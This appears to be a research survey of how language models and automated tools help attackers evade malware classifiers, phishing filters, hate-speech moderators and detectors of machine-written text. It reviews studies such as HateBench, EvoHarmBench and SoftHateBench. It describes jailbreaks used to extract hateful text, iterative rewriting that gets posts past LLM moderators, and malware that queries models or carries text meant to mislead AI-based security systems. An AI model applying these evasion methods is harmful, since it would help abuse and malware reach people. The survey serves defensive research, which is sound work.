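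The 88% evasion rate applies to one company's static model. Unit 42 had better access than most attackers, since it could see the classifier's exact scores, not just its verdicts. Unit 42 did not test how many of the scripts would have got past the company's complete product, which also uses behavioural analysis.

Thirteen security vendors on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of scanners, had flagged the original version of one phishing script. None flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. Unit 42 had tuned the script only against its own classifier, so this is evidence that evasion can transfer to other scanners. But it is a single script, chosen as an illustration, and Unit 42 reports "significant reductions" in detections across its samples without giving an average. Košťál and Jureček also note that products on VirusTotal may run with different settings from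 those that customers use, for example without cloud-based behavioural analysis.

Unit 42 then used rewriting to improve its classifier. It made 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added them to the training data. Detection of real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10%, which could mean 10 percentage points or a tenth of the previous rate.

The later scripts were real malware rather than the model's output, so the classifier had learned something useful beyond the habits of one model. Unit 42 suggests that the classifier became less sensitive to superficial changes, which criminals also make when they reuse old code. However, Unit 42 did not report a second round of rewriting against the retrained classifier, so it is unknown how well the classifier would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

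### Automated evasion without language models

Researchers automated malware evasion before they used language models for it. Their programs make many small changes to a file, often by adding harmless material, and learn which changes get it past a classifier. Košťál and Jureček ran five such programs on two collections of Windows malware. In the first collection, 18,441 of the 18,750 files that the EMBER classifier had caught evaded it after the changes (98.35%). In the second, 23,239 of 25,204 did (92.20%).

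Those rates are weak evidence about current antivirus products. EMBER caught only 42.1% of the unaltered files in the first collection, while EMBER2024, a newer version trained on more recent files, caught 97.6%. The evasion programs had little success against EMBER2024, and most of the ten leading antivirus products in the test resisted them. Košťál and Jureček also chose the best of several attempts for each file and did not check whether the altered malware still worked. Some of it probably didn't, since the tools sometimes produce faulty files.

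A program that evades a research classifier may also do much worse against commercial scanners. In an earlier study that Košťál and Jureček describe, a program trained against EMBER evaded it 53.84% of the time but evaded commercial scanners only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes evaded the commercial scanners more often, 11.65% of the time. The program had apparently learned weaknesses specific to EMBER. The developers of another program, however, reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two highly rated commercial scanners.

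*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker less information. The attacker saw only whether a detector flagged an app as malicious, and it could make at most 20 queries per app. Across seven static detectors for Android phones, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection, after an average of 7.4 queries. All seven detectors had caught every malicious app before the attacker changed it, so this figure fits the definition of an evasion rate well.

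Even an attacker that chose among the same changes at random got 59.4% of the malware through within the same limit, about 19 percentage points less than the trained attacker. Being able to query the target detector mattered more than training. When the researchers prepared the malware against a substitute detector and submitted it without further adjustment, only 43.3% passed.

Evasion also rose as the detector aged, from 70.0% for malware from its training year to 78.7% for malware from the following year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. An attack tested against an old detector can therefore look much stronger than it would against a current one.

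McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors on the altered malware. This reduced evasion to below 17%, even for attackers with full access to the detector, but the protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the training had not included. Retraining also depends on correct labels. When Košťál and Jureček added altered malware with false labels, amounting to 0.5% of the training data, evasion of the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

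The table sets these results beside Unit 42's.

| Study | Language model used | Target | Information available to the attacker | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Yes | The company's own JavaScript classifier | Exact scores | 88% |
| Košťál and Jureček | No | EMBER, 2018 version | Scores, used to choose the best of several attempts | 98.35% and 92.20% |
| McFadden and colleagues | No | Seven Android detectors | Verdicts only, at most 20 queries | 78.8% |

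The targets differ too much for the rates to show which method is best, but attackers clearly don't need a language model to evade a static classifier. Measuring the difference would require running both methods on the same files against the same scanner, which none of these studies did. Unit 42's comparison with a conventional obfuscator comes closest, but it compared only how the code looked.

Language models are more likely to contribute convenience and a more natural appearance. Older evasion programs can be awkward to use. Košťál and Jureček had to repair several and deal with frequent crashes, and one program made files in the second collection more than eleven times as large on average. A language model can restructure a script directly and requires less specialist knowledge. This matters most for scripts because they reach the victim as readable text. Most Windows programs arrive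 compiled into processor instructions, which are harder to rewrite without the source code.

### Malware that Google has linked to language models

Google provides the most detailed public record of how attackers have used language models in practice, rather than in laboratory tests. Its threat researchers publish regular reports on criminals' and governments' use of AI. Reports from November 2025 to May 2026 describe four families of malware that a model helped disguise.

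| Family | Google's report | The model's contribution | Status | Clues to the model's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental | Stored instructions for Gemini, Google's model, and a log of its replies |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Code for the next stage of the attack, written while the malware ran | Probably a proof of concept | Stored requests to Gemini |
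| CANFAIL | May 2026 | Harmless filler code | Used against Ukrainian organisations | Comments that described the filler as unused |
| LONGSTREAM | May 2026 | Harmless filler code | Used against Ukrainian organisations | Repetitive code unrelated to the malware's purpose |

PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the popular idea of malware that constantly changes its appearance. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the program as unfinished. The malware's author had disabled its self-update function, and it could not yet compromise a device or network.

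Each new version of the malware had to include the same access key and a way to request the next rewrite, so a signature might be able to match the parts that stayed the same. The malware also depended on a service that Google controls, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources associated with the malware. Running an open-weight model on the attacker's own server would avoid this dependence on Google, though the malware would still have to contact that server.

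The same report lists three other families that attackers had used in real operations, but none used a model to rewrite itself. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine, queried an open-weight model for commands to collect documents. This may have helped PROMPTSTEAL evade static analysis, since the commands were not in the program for a scanner to find. QUIETVAULT used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and access keys, and FRUITSHELL contained text meant to mislead AI-based security systems.

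HONESTCUE used a similar idea for a different purpose. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sent Gemini requests for code that would download and start another piece of malware, then ran that code in memory without saving it as a file. A scanner that examines files would have nothing to read at that stage. Google notes that the requests would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know their purpose, which makes them hard for a model's developer to refuse. Behavioural analysis can still observe the download and the new program's actions.

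Google suspects that one person or a small group was developing HONESTCUE. Many samples differed only slightly, and a single account had uploaded them to VirusTotal, possibly to test them against antivirus products. If so, the attacker's tests also gave Google a record of how the malware developed.

CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, the two families that attackers used in operations, relied on a much simpler method. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) links them to suspected Russian attackers, who hid the malicious parts among large amounts of inactive code. Spammers did much the same when they padded messages with innocent words. The attackers had used a model to produce the inactive code before the attack began, so neither family needed to contact a model for its disguise, and closing the attackers' model account afterwards would not have stopped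 the attack.

The filler was carelessly written. Comments in CANFAIL marked some blocks of code as unused, and LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google found a similar trace in COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a cryptocurrency exchange. Its code contained long messages describing each step of the theft. They all began with the same label, which Google calls a unique fingerprint for the kit.

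Such clues helped Google recognise code written by a model, but they also bias the record, because analysts may mistake a model's code for a person's if an attacker removes the comments or uses a model that writes more concisely. Google's reports therefore show some of the ways attackers use models, but not how common the practice is. None of the four descriptions includes the share of scanners that missed the malware.

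Later reports put more emphasis on speed and automation than on disguise. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) summarises Google's September findings that a Chinese-linked group had used models to write obfuscated malware, among other tasks, and that a criminal group had used an AI coding tool to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in November Google described a system that attacked known software flaws without human input. Speed can help attackers evade signatures even when the code has no special disguise, because a six-hour campaign may be over before defenders have analysed a sample.

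### The attachment that Microsoft blocked

According to Microsoft's report on the disguised phishing attachment, the company detected the emails on 18 August 2025. They came from a small business's hijacked account. The attackers addressed each message to the sender and hid the real recipients in the blind copy field. The email looked like a notice about a shared file. Its attachment had a name that suggested a PDF, but it was an SVG file, an image format that can contain scripts.

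The file imitated a company's performance dashboard, with chart elements that were invisible on the screen. Most phishing code is hidden with encryption or scrambled text, but this file encoded its malicious instructions as a long series of ordinary business terms, and a script turned the terms back into working code. Opening the file took the victim to a web page with a CAPTCHA, a test to check that a visitor is human. Microsoft expects a fake sign-in page would have come next, but its analysts saw only the first page because the filter had blocked the campaign.

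Besides the addressing pattern, the file type and the known phishing domain, Microsoft lists two other signals that exposed the campaign. One was that the website tracked visitors and collected details of their browsers, which some phishing sites do to decide who sees the fake page. The other was the obfuscation itself, which the filter could detect even though the method was too new to have a signature.

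A better model-written disguise might remove that last signal. Unit 42's rewritten scripts looked much like ordinary code, whereas this attachment contained an elaborate decoding system that no real dashboard would need.

Microsoft's analysts suspected AI only when they examined the file, and asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant, for an assessment. It identified five clues: long descriptive names with random endings, an unnecessarily elaborate structure, generic comments in formal business language, a formulaic method of disguise, and formal elements of the file format that the attack didn't need. Microsoft argues that filters can use such oddities as new signals.

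The case gives only limited support for that. Another model judged that the code was written by AI, and nobody knows for certain that it was. Programmers now use AI for much of their legitimate work, so harmless files will contain many of the same traits. A filter that treated verbose comments as evidence of malware could block a lot of honest software. The clues are more useful for linking attacks, because a distinctive style shared by several malicious files may point to the same attacker or tool.

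### How much AI-related malware reaches its targets

Unit 42 reached a more reassuring conclusion almost two years after its experiment. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), it examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in the company's customer data. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's software raised an alert for every one. The rest were mostly researchers' demonstrations, samples that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

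Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe a language model helped to write. Its developer compiled at least seven versions within six days in January 2025. That pace suggests that a model can help developers produce variants faster, but the scanner detected them all.

The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. It had a valid digital signature from a software company, which at first made it look less suspicious to static analysis. Rewriting the code could not have supplied that signature. The scanner detected that few programs in the affected organisations came from that company and that the file's entropy was close to the maximum. A sandbox test then confirmed that it was malware.

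Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, so existing defences still work. This is compatible with the 88% evasion rate from 2024, because that experiment tested only a static classifier, while customers' computers also had behavioural analysis, sandbox tests and checks on who had signed a program.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, though. The data from customers' computers end in June 2025, before Google reported any of the four families above, and models have improved a great deal since. The 405 samples were also files that someone had already identified as related to AI, so they could not include malware that nobody had recognised. Unit 42 searched for the samples by hash, so if attackers had used a model to produce a different version for each victim, the search would have missed every version not already in the collection.

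## Hate speech and other moderated posts

Phishing emails and malware need a destination, such as a fake sign-in page or an attacker's server, that filters can block. A hateful comment does its harm as soon as someone reads it, without any such destination. Moderation systems can still consider an account's age and behaviour, but they depend more on the post's wording, which a language model can change most easily.

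### How a moderation classifier learns

To build a moderation classifier, developers collect posts, have people label each one as hateful or acceptable, and adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the posts labeled hateful from the rest, which may be the meaning of an insult but may also be a swear word or the name of a group that people on that site often attack.

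Such shortcuts work as long as new posts resemble those the classifier learned from. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) point out in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that most toxicity classifiers learn from human-written posts from one source, such as Twitter, and often misjudge text that a language model wrote. These classifiers also rely too much on individual words and disproportionately flag comments that mention minority groups.

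Like phishing detectors, moderation classifiers can score high accuracy despite these weaknesses when most test items are harmless. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained two classifiers on 50,000 Wikipedia comments, and both were 93% to 95% accurate on a realistic mix in which 7.9% of comments were toxic. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, they were only 78% and 80% accurate.

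Moderation filters also have trouble with unfamiliar words. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, on 7,665 sentences built from 237 hateful templates. Each template had a gap for the targeted group, which the researchers filled with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a coded term. Sentences with slurs scored lower on average than those with ordinary names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic, probably because Perspective did not recognise some of the slurs as names for a group.

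### HateBench

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on text written by language models. They asked six models for negative, neutral and positive statements about 34 groups, defined by features such as religion, race, sexuality and disability. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and dropped the refusals, which left 7,838 samples, 3,641 of them hateful.

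They used the same F1 score as one of the phishing studies. If *P* is the share of flagged samples that were hateful and *R* the share of hateful samples that the detector flagged, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Shen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for hateful and harmless samples, then averaged the two, so a detector loses points for flagging harmless text as well as for missing hate. The table gives the scores of four detectors, where 1 is a perfect score.

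| Detector | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate (TweetNLP) | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that existing detectors cannot identify hate speech from more capable models. But judging by their own figures, Perspective may instead have been mistaking profanity for hate speech. GPT-4 often used profanity for emphasis, and 53% of its harmless samples contained it, against 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

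Perspective caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful samples, by a rough estimate from the published counts. GPT-4 wrote 726 harmless samples and 321 hateful ones, and with so many false positives, Perspective could score 0.621 only by catching nearly all of the hateful ones. The same calculation gives about 94% for GPT-3.5. So false positives, some of them caused by profanity, account for nearly all of the fall in Perspective's score. They are a problem for people who swear in friendly posts, but they do not help anyone get hate speech past the filter.

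All eight detectors scored higher on the model-written samples as a whole than on human-written posts, although the human posts came from a different collection with its own labels.

### Deliberate alteration

Language models can produce hate speech in bulk. Shen and colleagues mention bots that used GPT-4chan, a model trained on an extremist message board, to publish 15,000 posts in one day, around 10% of all posts on the platform. On a site with working filters, most such posts would have to be disguised to get through.

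Researchers ran five automated attacks on 120 hateful samples that the detectors Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all recognised. The attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings. The most successful attack got 96.6% of the samples past Perspective, 97.4% past Moderation and 97.5% past TweetHate, with an average of 207 to 329 queries per sample.

In a manual check, between 73% and 93% of the altered samples were as hateful as the originals, depending on the detector. The rest were not, mainly because the attack had changed the words that identified the targeted group. When the researchers ruled out such changes, the attack's success rate was between 85% and 96%, and at least 95% of the samples they checked were as hateful as the originals.

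These results are weak evidence about what language models add to evasion, because the models wrote the hateful text but a 2020 program that swaps individual words disguised it. Only one of the five attacks used a language model, a small open-weight one that paraphrased whole samples. It needed just 11 to 19 queries and evaded the detectors 82% to 94% of the time, but only 35% to 44% of its paraphrases were still equally hateful. It therefore evaded the detectors while keeping the text equally hateful for roughly 29% to 42% of the samples.

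Shen and colleagues also report a faster version of the word-swapping attack. It took one thirteenth of the time against Perspective and one twenty-first against Moderation, but evaded them in only 47.1% and 32.7% of cases, respectively. Measured by time per post that got through, it was about six and a half to seven times as fast as the slower version.

### The replication

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with current versions of the detectors and three additional language models. On the original 120 samples, most of their success rates were within one percentage point of the published ones. On a new random selection from the same collection, the attacks' success rates were 6.2 percentage points lower on average.

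Shen and colleagues originally selected the samples for Moderation with a lower threshold than the one they later used to judge the attacks. As a result, six of the 120 samples counted as evading Moderation before anyone changed them, which made the attacks look more successful than they were.

Becker and colleagues also tested OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-Moderation. Attack success rates differed from those against its predecessor by about five percentage points on average, and were mostly lower. The drop was larger, 13 points, for the attack that had to leave the group's name unchanged. The weakest attack still evaded the new model 71.1% of the time on the original samples and 66.7% on the new selection.

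The replication found a much larger change in the models that write the text. Each model received 1,836 requests, in the same mix as before.

| Model | Hateful samples in HateBench | Hateful samples in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | Not tested | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not tested | 1,253 |

The zeros show that two published jailbreaks no longer work on these OpenAI models, but other jailbreaks might. GPT-OSS is an open-weight model, so developers can train a model to refuse such requests even if they release its parameters. But attackers can choose their model, and Mistral-7B-Instruct is free to download and small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. As long as one such model complies, refusals by other models do little to limit the supply of hateful text.

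The count of 1,253 is approximate because Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, label their samples. In a check of 900 samples, it agreed with people 87.6% of the time, and its most common error was labelling harmless text as hateful. Half of the requests to each model asked for positive or neutral statements, so at least 335 of the Mistral samples labelled hateful were responses to those requests. Jailbreaks may have made some of these responses hateful, but others are probably labelling errors.

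GPT-5-mini's labels also may not be reliable enough for comparing detectors. On the original HateBench samples, which people had labelled, its F1 score for hate was 0.865, about the same as that of the best detector in that study. On the samples that GPT-5-mini labelled, OpenAI's omni-Moderation scored best on every measure. Becker and colleagues suspect that this is partly because both models come from OpenAI. The comparison of attacks on the original samples does not have this problem, because those samples have human labels.

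In the replication, Becker and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 score. At that setting, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, some of them openly friendly. The researchers attribute this to the thresholds they chose, because the original results do not show the same pattern.

### Rewriting after every rejection

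HateBench's attacks followed fixed procedures, whereas *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model can learn from each rejection. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts cover abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures customers to other sites. People had already disguised them, for example with sound-alike words or coded expressions.

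The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. For each group, a language model rewrote the posts over 12 rounds and revised its approach in response to the moderator's verdicts and reasons. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and a language model judged that a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning.

All 13 moderators were language models following written instructions. Such moderators can be manipulated by the text they read, but EvoHarmBench tested only whether they could recognise disguised content. The seven that were leading commercial or open-weight models missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts and 80.3% of the rewritten versions.

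| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |

The 80.3% includes posts that the moderators had missed from the start, so it is not an evasion rate. Even if all of those posts passed again, at least 68% of the posts that the moderators had blocked must have got through after rewriting. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. An attacker who needs a dozen rounds is harder to spot than one who needs the hundreds of queries that HateBench's word-swapping attack needed.

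Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise. Their average success rate was 62.5%, compared with 89.8% for gambling and fraud and 91.7% for pornography, and it fell to 46.8% against GPT-5.5. Abuse may be harder to disguise because an insult has to stay recognisable as an insult, whereas a gambling advertisement only has to show interested customers where to go.

The results depended heavily on which model rewrote the posts. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Jian and colleagues chose because it refuses fewer requests. Its rewrites succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.0% of the time. The success rate for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, was 39.9%, slightly above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 usually refused, removed the harmful content or returned a warning, so its rate was only 12.3%, well below the rate for unaltered posts.

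Rewrites also transferred between moderators. The researchers tested rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini on one of the other two, and between 48.7% and 55.4% evaded moderation. The same moderators missed 14 to 21 percentage points fewer of the original posts.

The high rates partly reflect the test's design. All the posts came from people who had already evaded a platform's moderation, so they were harder to catch than average. The instructions for advertising posts also told the moderators to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient. Stricter instructions would presumably have stopped more posts, but this leniency does not explain the rise after rewriting, since the instructions stayed the same. Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so it is unknown how many legitimate posts stricter instructions would have blocked.

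The automatic check on meaning, however, seems to have been cautious. Human reviewers judged 81.3% of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation to be still harmful, including many that the check had rejected. The reviewers had to say whether a rewrite still conveyed the original intent, which may be easier than working out its meaning while scrolling past it.

### Coded language without AI

People disguise their posts without help from language models, by changing words so that readers still understand them but automated moderation misses them. Researchers call this algospeak. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of online communities around romance games, found that nearly 40% of toxic passages on the Chinese social network Weibo used evasive variation. About two thirds of these passages relied on the community's own slang and memes.

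Readers seem to have little trouble understanding toxic posts with evasive variation. These posts drew 26.76 comments on average, compared with 8.37 for direct ones. The paper concludes that moderation misses the most visible abuse. The difference could also arise because moderators remove direct insults sooner, before many people can comment.

People also change their wording after a rejection, much as EvoHarmBench's rewriting model did, but more slowly. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that after the gaming platform's chat filter masked users' messages, the users adapted their language to get around it.

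Much coded language is not abusive. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of more than 200,000 film summaries from 96 Chinese YouTube channels. The creators changed words they thought would trigger moderation, which Zhao attributes partly to a lack of trust between users and platforms. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) adds that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves. A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of abuse would therefore block many legitimate posts.

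Language models can help filters interpret coded words, at least once a code is established. *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) found that GPT-4 correctly interpreted 79.4% of known algospeak terms shown alone and 98.5% shown with an example sentence. But the terms came from published research, so many of them may have been in GPT-4's training data. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that even strong models often failed to detect coded language in real Chinese reviews.

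### Being understood and being detected

A post that nobody can decode is useless to its author, which suggests that disguise has a natural limit. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a trade-off. Let *d* be the amount of disguise, *U*(*d*) the share of readers who still understand the post, and *D*(*d*) the probability that a filter detects it. Both fall as *d* rises, and the attacker looks for the value of *d* that maximises

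*U*(*d*) × [1 − *D*(*d*)]

Suppose 90% of readers understand a lightly disguised post, but the filter catches it 80% of the time. Multiplying the share of readers who understand the post by its chance of passing the filter gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 60% of readers understand a more heavily disguised post and the filter catches it 30% of the time, the product rises to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If a post always passes but only 10% of readers understand it, the product is 0.10.

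Fillies and colleagues use the term Majority Understandable Modulation for the point at which most readers can no longer understand a disguised post. This point depends on what readers already know, so a close community can understand much more heavily disguised posts than a general audience can.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19 and disguised each one in seven ways at five strengths, which gave 700 items. They then tested seven language models on identifying the false claims and, separately, on recovering the original words.

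When claims were disguised with code words, all seven models lost the ability to recover the original words before they lost the ability to detect the claims. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it took an average of 2.7 code words before half the claims escaped detection, but only 0.85 before it failed to recover half the words. Simple misspellings barely hindered either task. With another kind of disguise, four of the seven models stopped detecting most claims while they could still recover most of the words.

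The study had no human readers, so these results apply to people only if people read as language models do. It also used only 20 claims on one subject, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about hate speech. The test of understanding is unsuitable for paraphrase because it required the models to reconstruct the original words almost exactly. A model that understood a paraphrase but worded the claim differently would have failed.

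### Fluent paraphrase

A fluent paraphrase contains no strange words for a reader to decode, so it might avoid the trade-off. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) offer the best test of this in *SoftHateBench*, which used human readers as well as detectors. They used a language model to turn each of 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections into a calm argument with the same hostile conclusion. They also produced two further versions of each post that avoided naming the group directly, and the second of these also disguised the hostility.

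Twelve detectors judged all the versions. Three trained annotators judged 500 examples of each rewritten version, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Version | Flagged by detectors, on average | Hostile view recognisable to annotators | Group recognisable to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Calm argument | 43.5% | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| Group named indirectly | 32.9% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
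| Hostility also veiled | 21.2% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

Rewriting the hostile posts as calm arguments cut detection by 33 percentage points, yet annotators still recognised the hostile view in 85% of cases. Between the calm argument and the most veiled version, detection fell by another 22 points, but human recognition also fell by 21. Ordinary readers would probably miss the hostile view more often than the annotators, who were trained and knew what to look for.

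The averages also include detectors that performed very differently. Three older classifiers, trained on labelled posts, caught an average of 6.8% of the most veiled versions. GPT-5-mini, the best detector on those versions, caught 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the annotators. This suggests that much of the gap comes from classifiers that depend on offensive words, and that better models can close part of it.

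Su and colleagues also gave the models the unstated premise behind each argument, to test what they were missing. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, detection of the most veiled versions rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Su and colleagues conclude that models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. However, the premise often states the accusation against the group outright, so supplying it gives away much of the answer.

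Paraphrasing a post as a calm argument to get it past moderation works better for propaganda than for threats, because a polite message loses much of its power to frighten or humiliate a particular person. Attempts to turn an audience against a group, as in some influence campaigns, may lose little by being polite and may even gain credibility.

Stricter filtering would also do the most damage when applied to propaganda of this kind. Detectors performed worst on posts about politics and social class, where hostility often takes the form of a policy proposal. SoftHateBench did not measure how many legitimate arguments the detectors would wrongly flag, so the highest-scoring detector may simply be the one most likely to label political opinions hateful.

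## Detectors of machine-written text

A language model can reword a phishing email or a hateful post until a filter no longer recognises it. If filters could detect that a model wrote the new version, the rewording would expose abusive material instead of hiding it. Several companies sell detectors that they say can identify machine-written text, and schools, publishers and online platforms use them.

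A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a human or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is harmful. Its false positives are human-written texts that it labels as machine-written.

### Classifiers, predictability tests and watermarks

Some detectors are classifiers like those used in moderation, but trained on texts labelled as written by a person or by a model. OpenAI built an early one using output from GPT-2, its 2019 model. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are also trained classifiers. Such detectors may miss text from a new model if it writes differently from the models in their training data.

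Predictability tests need no such examples. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, and it tends to choose likely ones. A detector can run a finished text through a model of its own and measure how likely each word was. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to word *i* based on the words before it. The perplexity is 10 if every word had a probability of 1/10, and 50 if every word had a probability of 1/50. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, although a person who writes in stock phrases will also score low. Binoculars, a freely available detector, corrects for unusual subject matter by comparing the predictions of two models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much the perplexity varies within a text.

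A watermark is a pattern that the generating model leaves in its word choices. In one popular scheme, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word, and the model favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text by a person will contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, which hardly ever happens by chance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) cites a test on news articles in which this watermark identified 99.8% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

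### A bound on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. To find it, consider every possible set of texts, and compare the probability that a machine text falls into the set with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities. It is 0 if people and machines write exactly alike and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector,

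AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.5, it can be at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

The formula follows from a simpler constraint. At any threshold, the share of machine text that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. This constraint matters more to filter operators than the AUROC, because they can accept only a few false positives. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches 21% of machine text if TV is 0.2 and 51% if TV is 0.5. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

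The bound holds for any two kinds of text, so it can't be used alone to predict how good detectors will be. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also had to assume that TV shrinks as models improve. They supported this assumption with a toy language and with GPT-2 models of increasing size. For the GPT-2 test, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation manageable. This grouping can hide differences between human and machine text but cannot create them, so the true TV may have been much larger than their estimate.

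Measurements of current detectors suggest that it often is. The same constraint implies that TV is at least the share of machine text that a detector catches minus its false positive rate. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram flagged none of 495 passages by human authors and caught all 297 that recent models had written from a short, plain request. GPTZero also had no false positives and missed two of the 297. For this kind of text, TV must therefore be close to 1. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports equally accurate results for both products on 200 human and 200 machine texts.

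Machine-written text is harder to distinguish from human writing when the model is asked to imitate a person's style. Epoch AI showed models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Among the detectors tested, Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the three missed between 24% and 29%.

### Why more text helps

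Within weeks, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). They accept the formula but point out that a detector often has more than one text to judge. For example, a social network can look at a hundred posts from a suspected bot account.

Suppose that 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human-written ones have a certain trait, and that they don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2. A detector that flags every post with the trait catches 60% of the machine posts but also flags 40% of the human ones, which is too many to be useful. If it instead checks 100 posts from each account and flags the accounts where more than half have the trait, it catches about 97% of the machine accounts and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the human ones.

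In general, the TV between two collections of *n* texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. If δ is the TV for a single text and ε the AUROC that the detector should reach, the number of texts it needs is

*n* = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)))

Ω means that *n* must grow at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Halving the distance between human and machine text therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. Longer texts help in the same way as more texts, because each sentence adds evidence.

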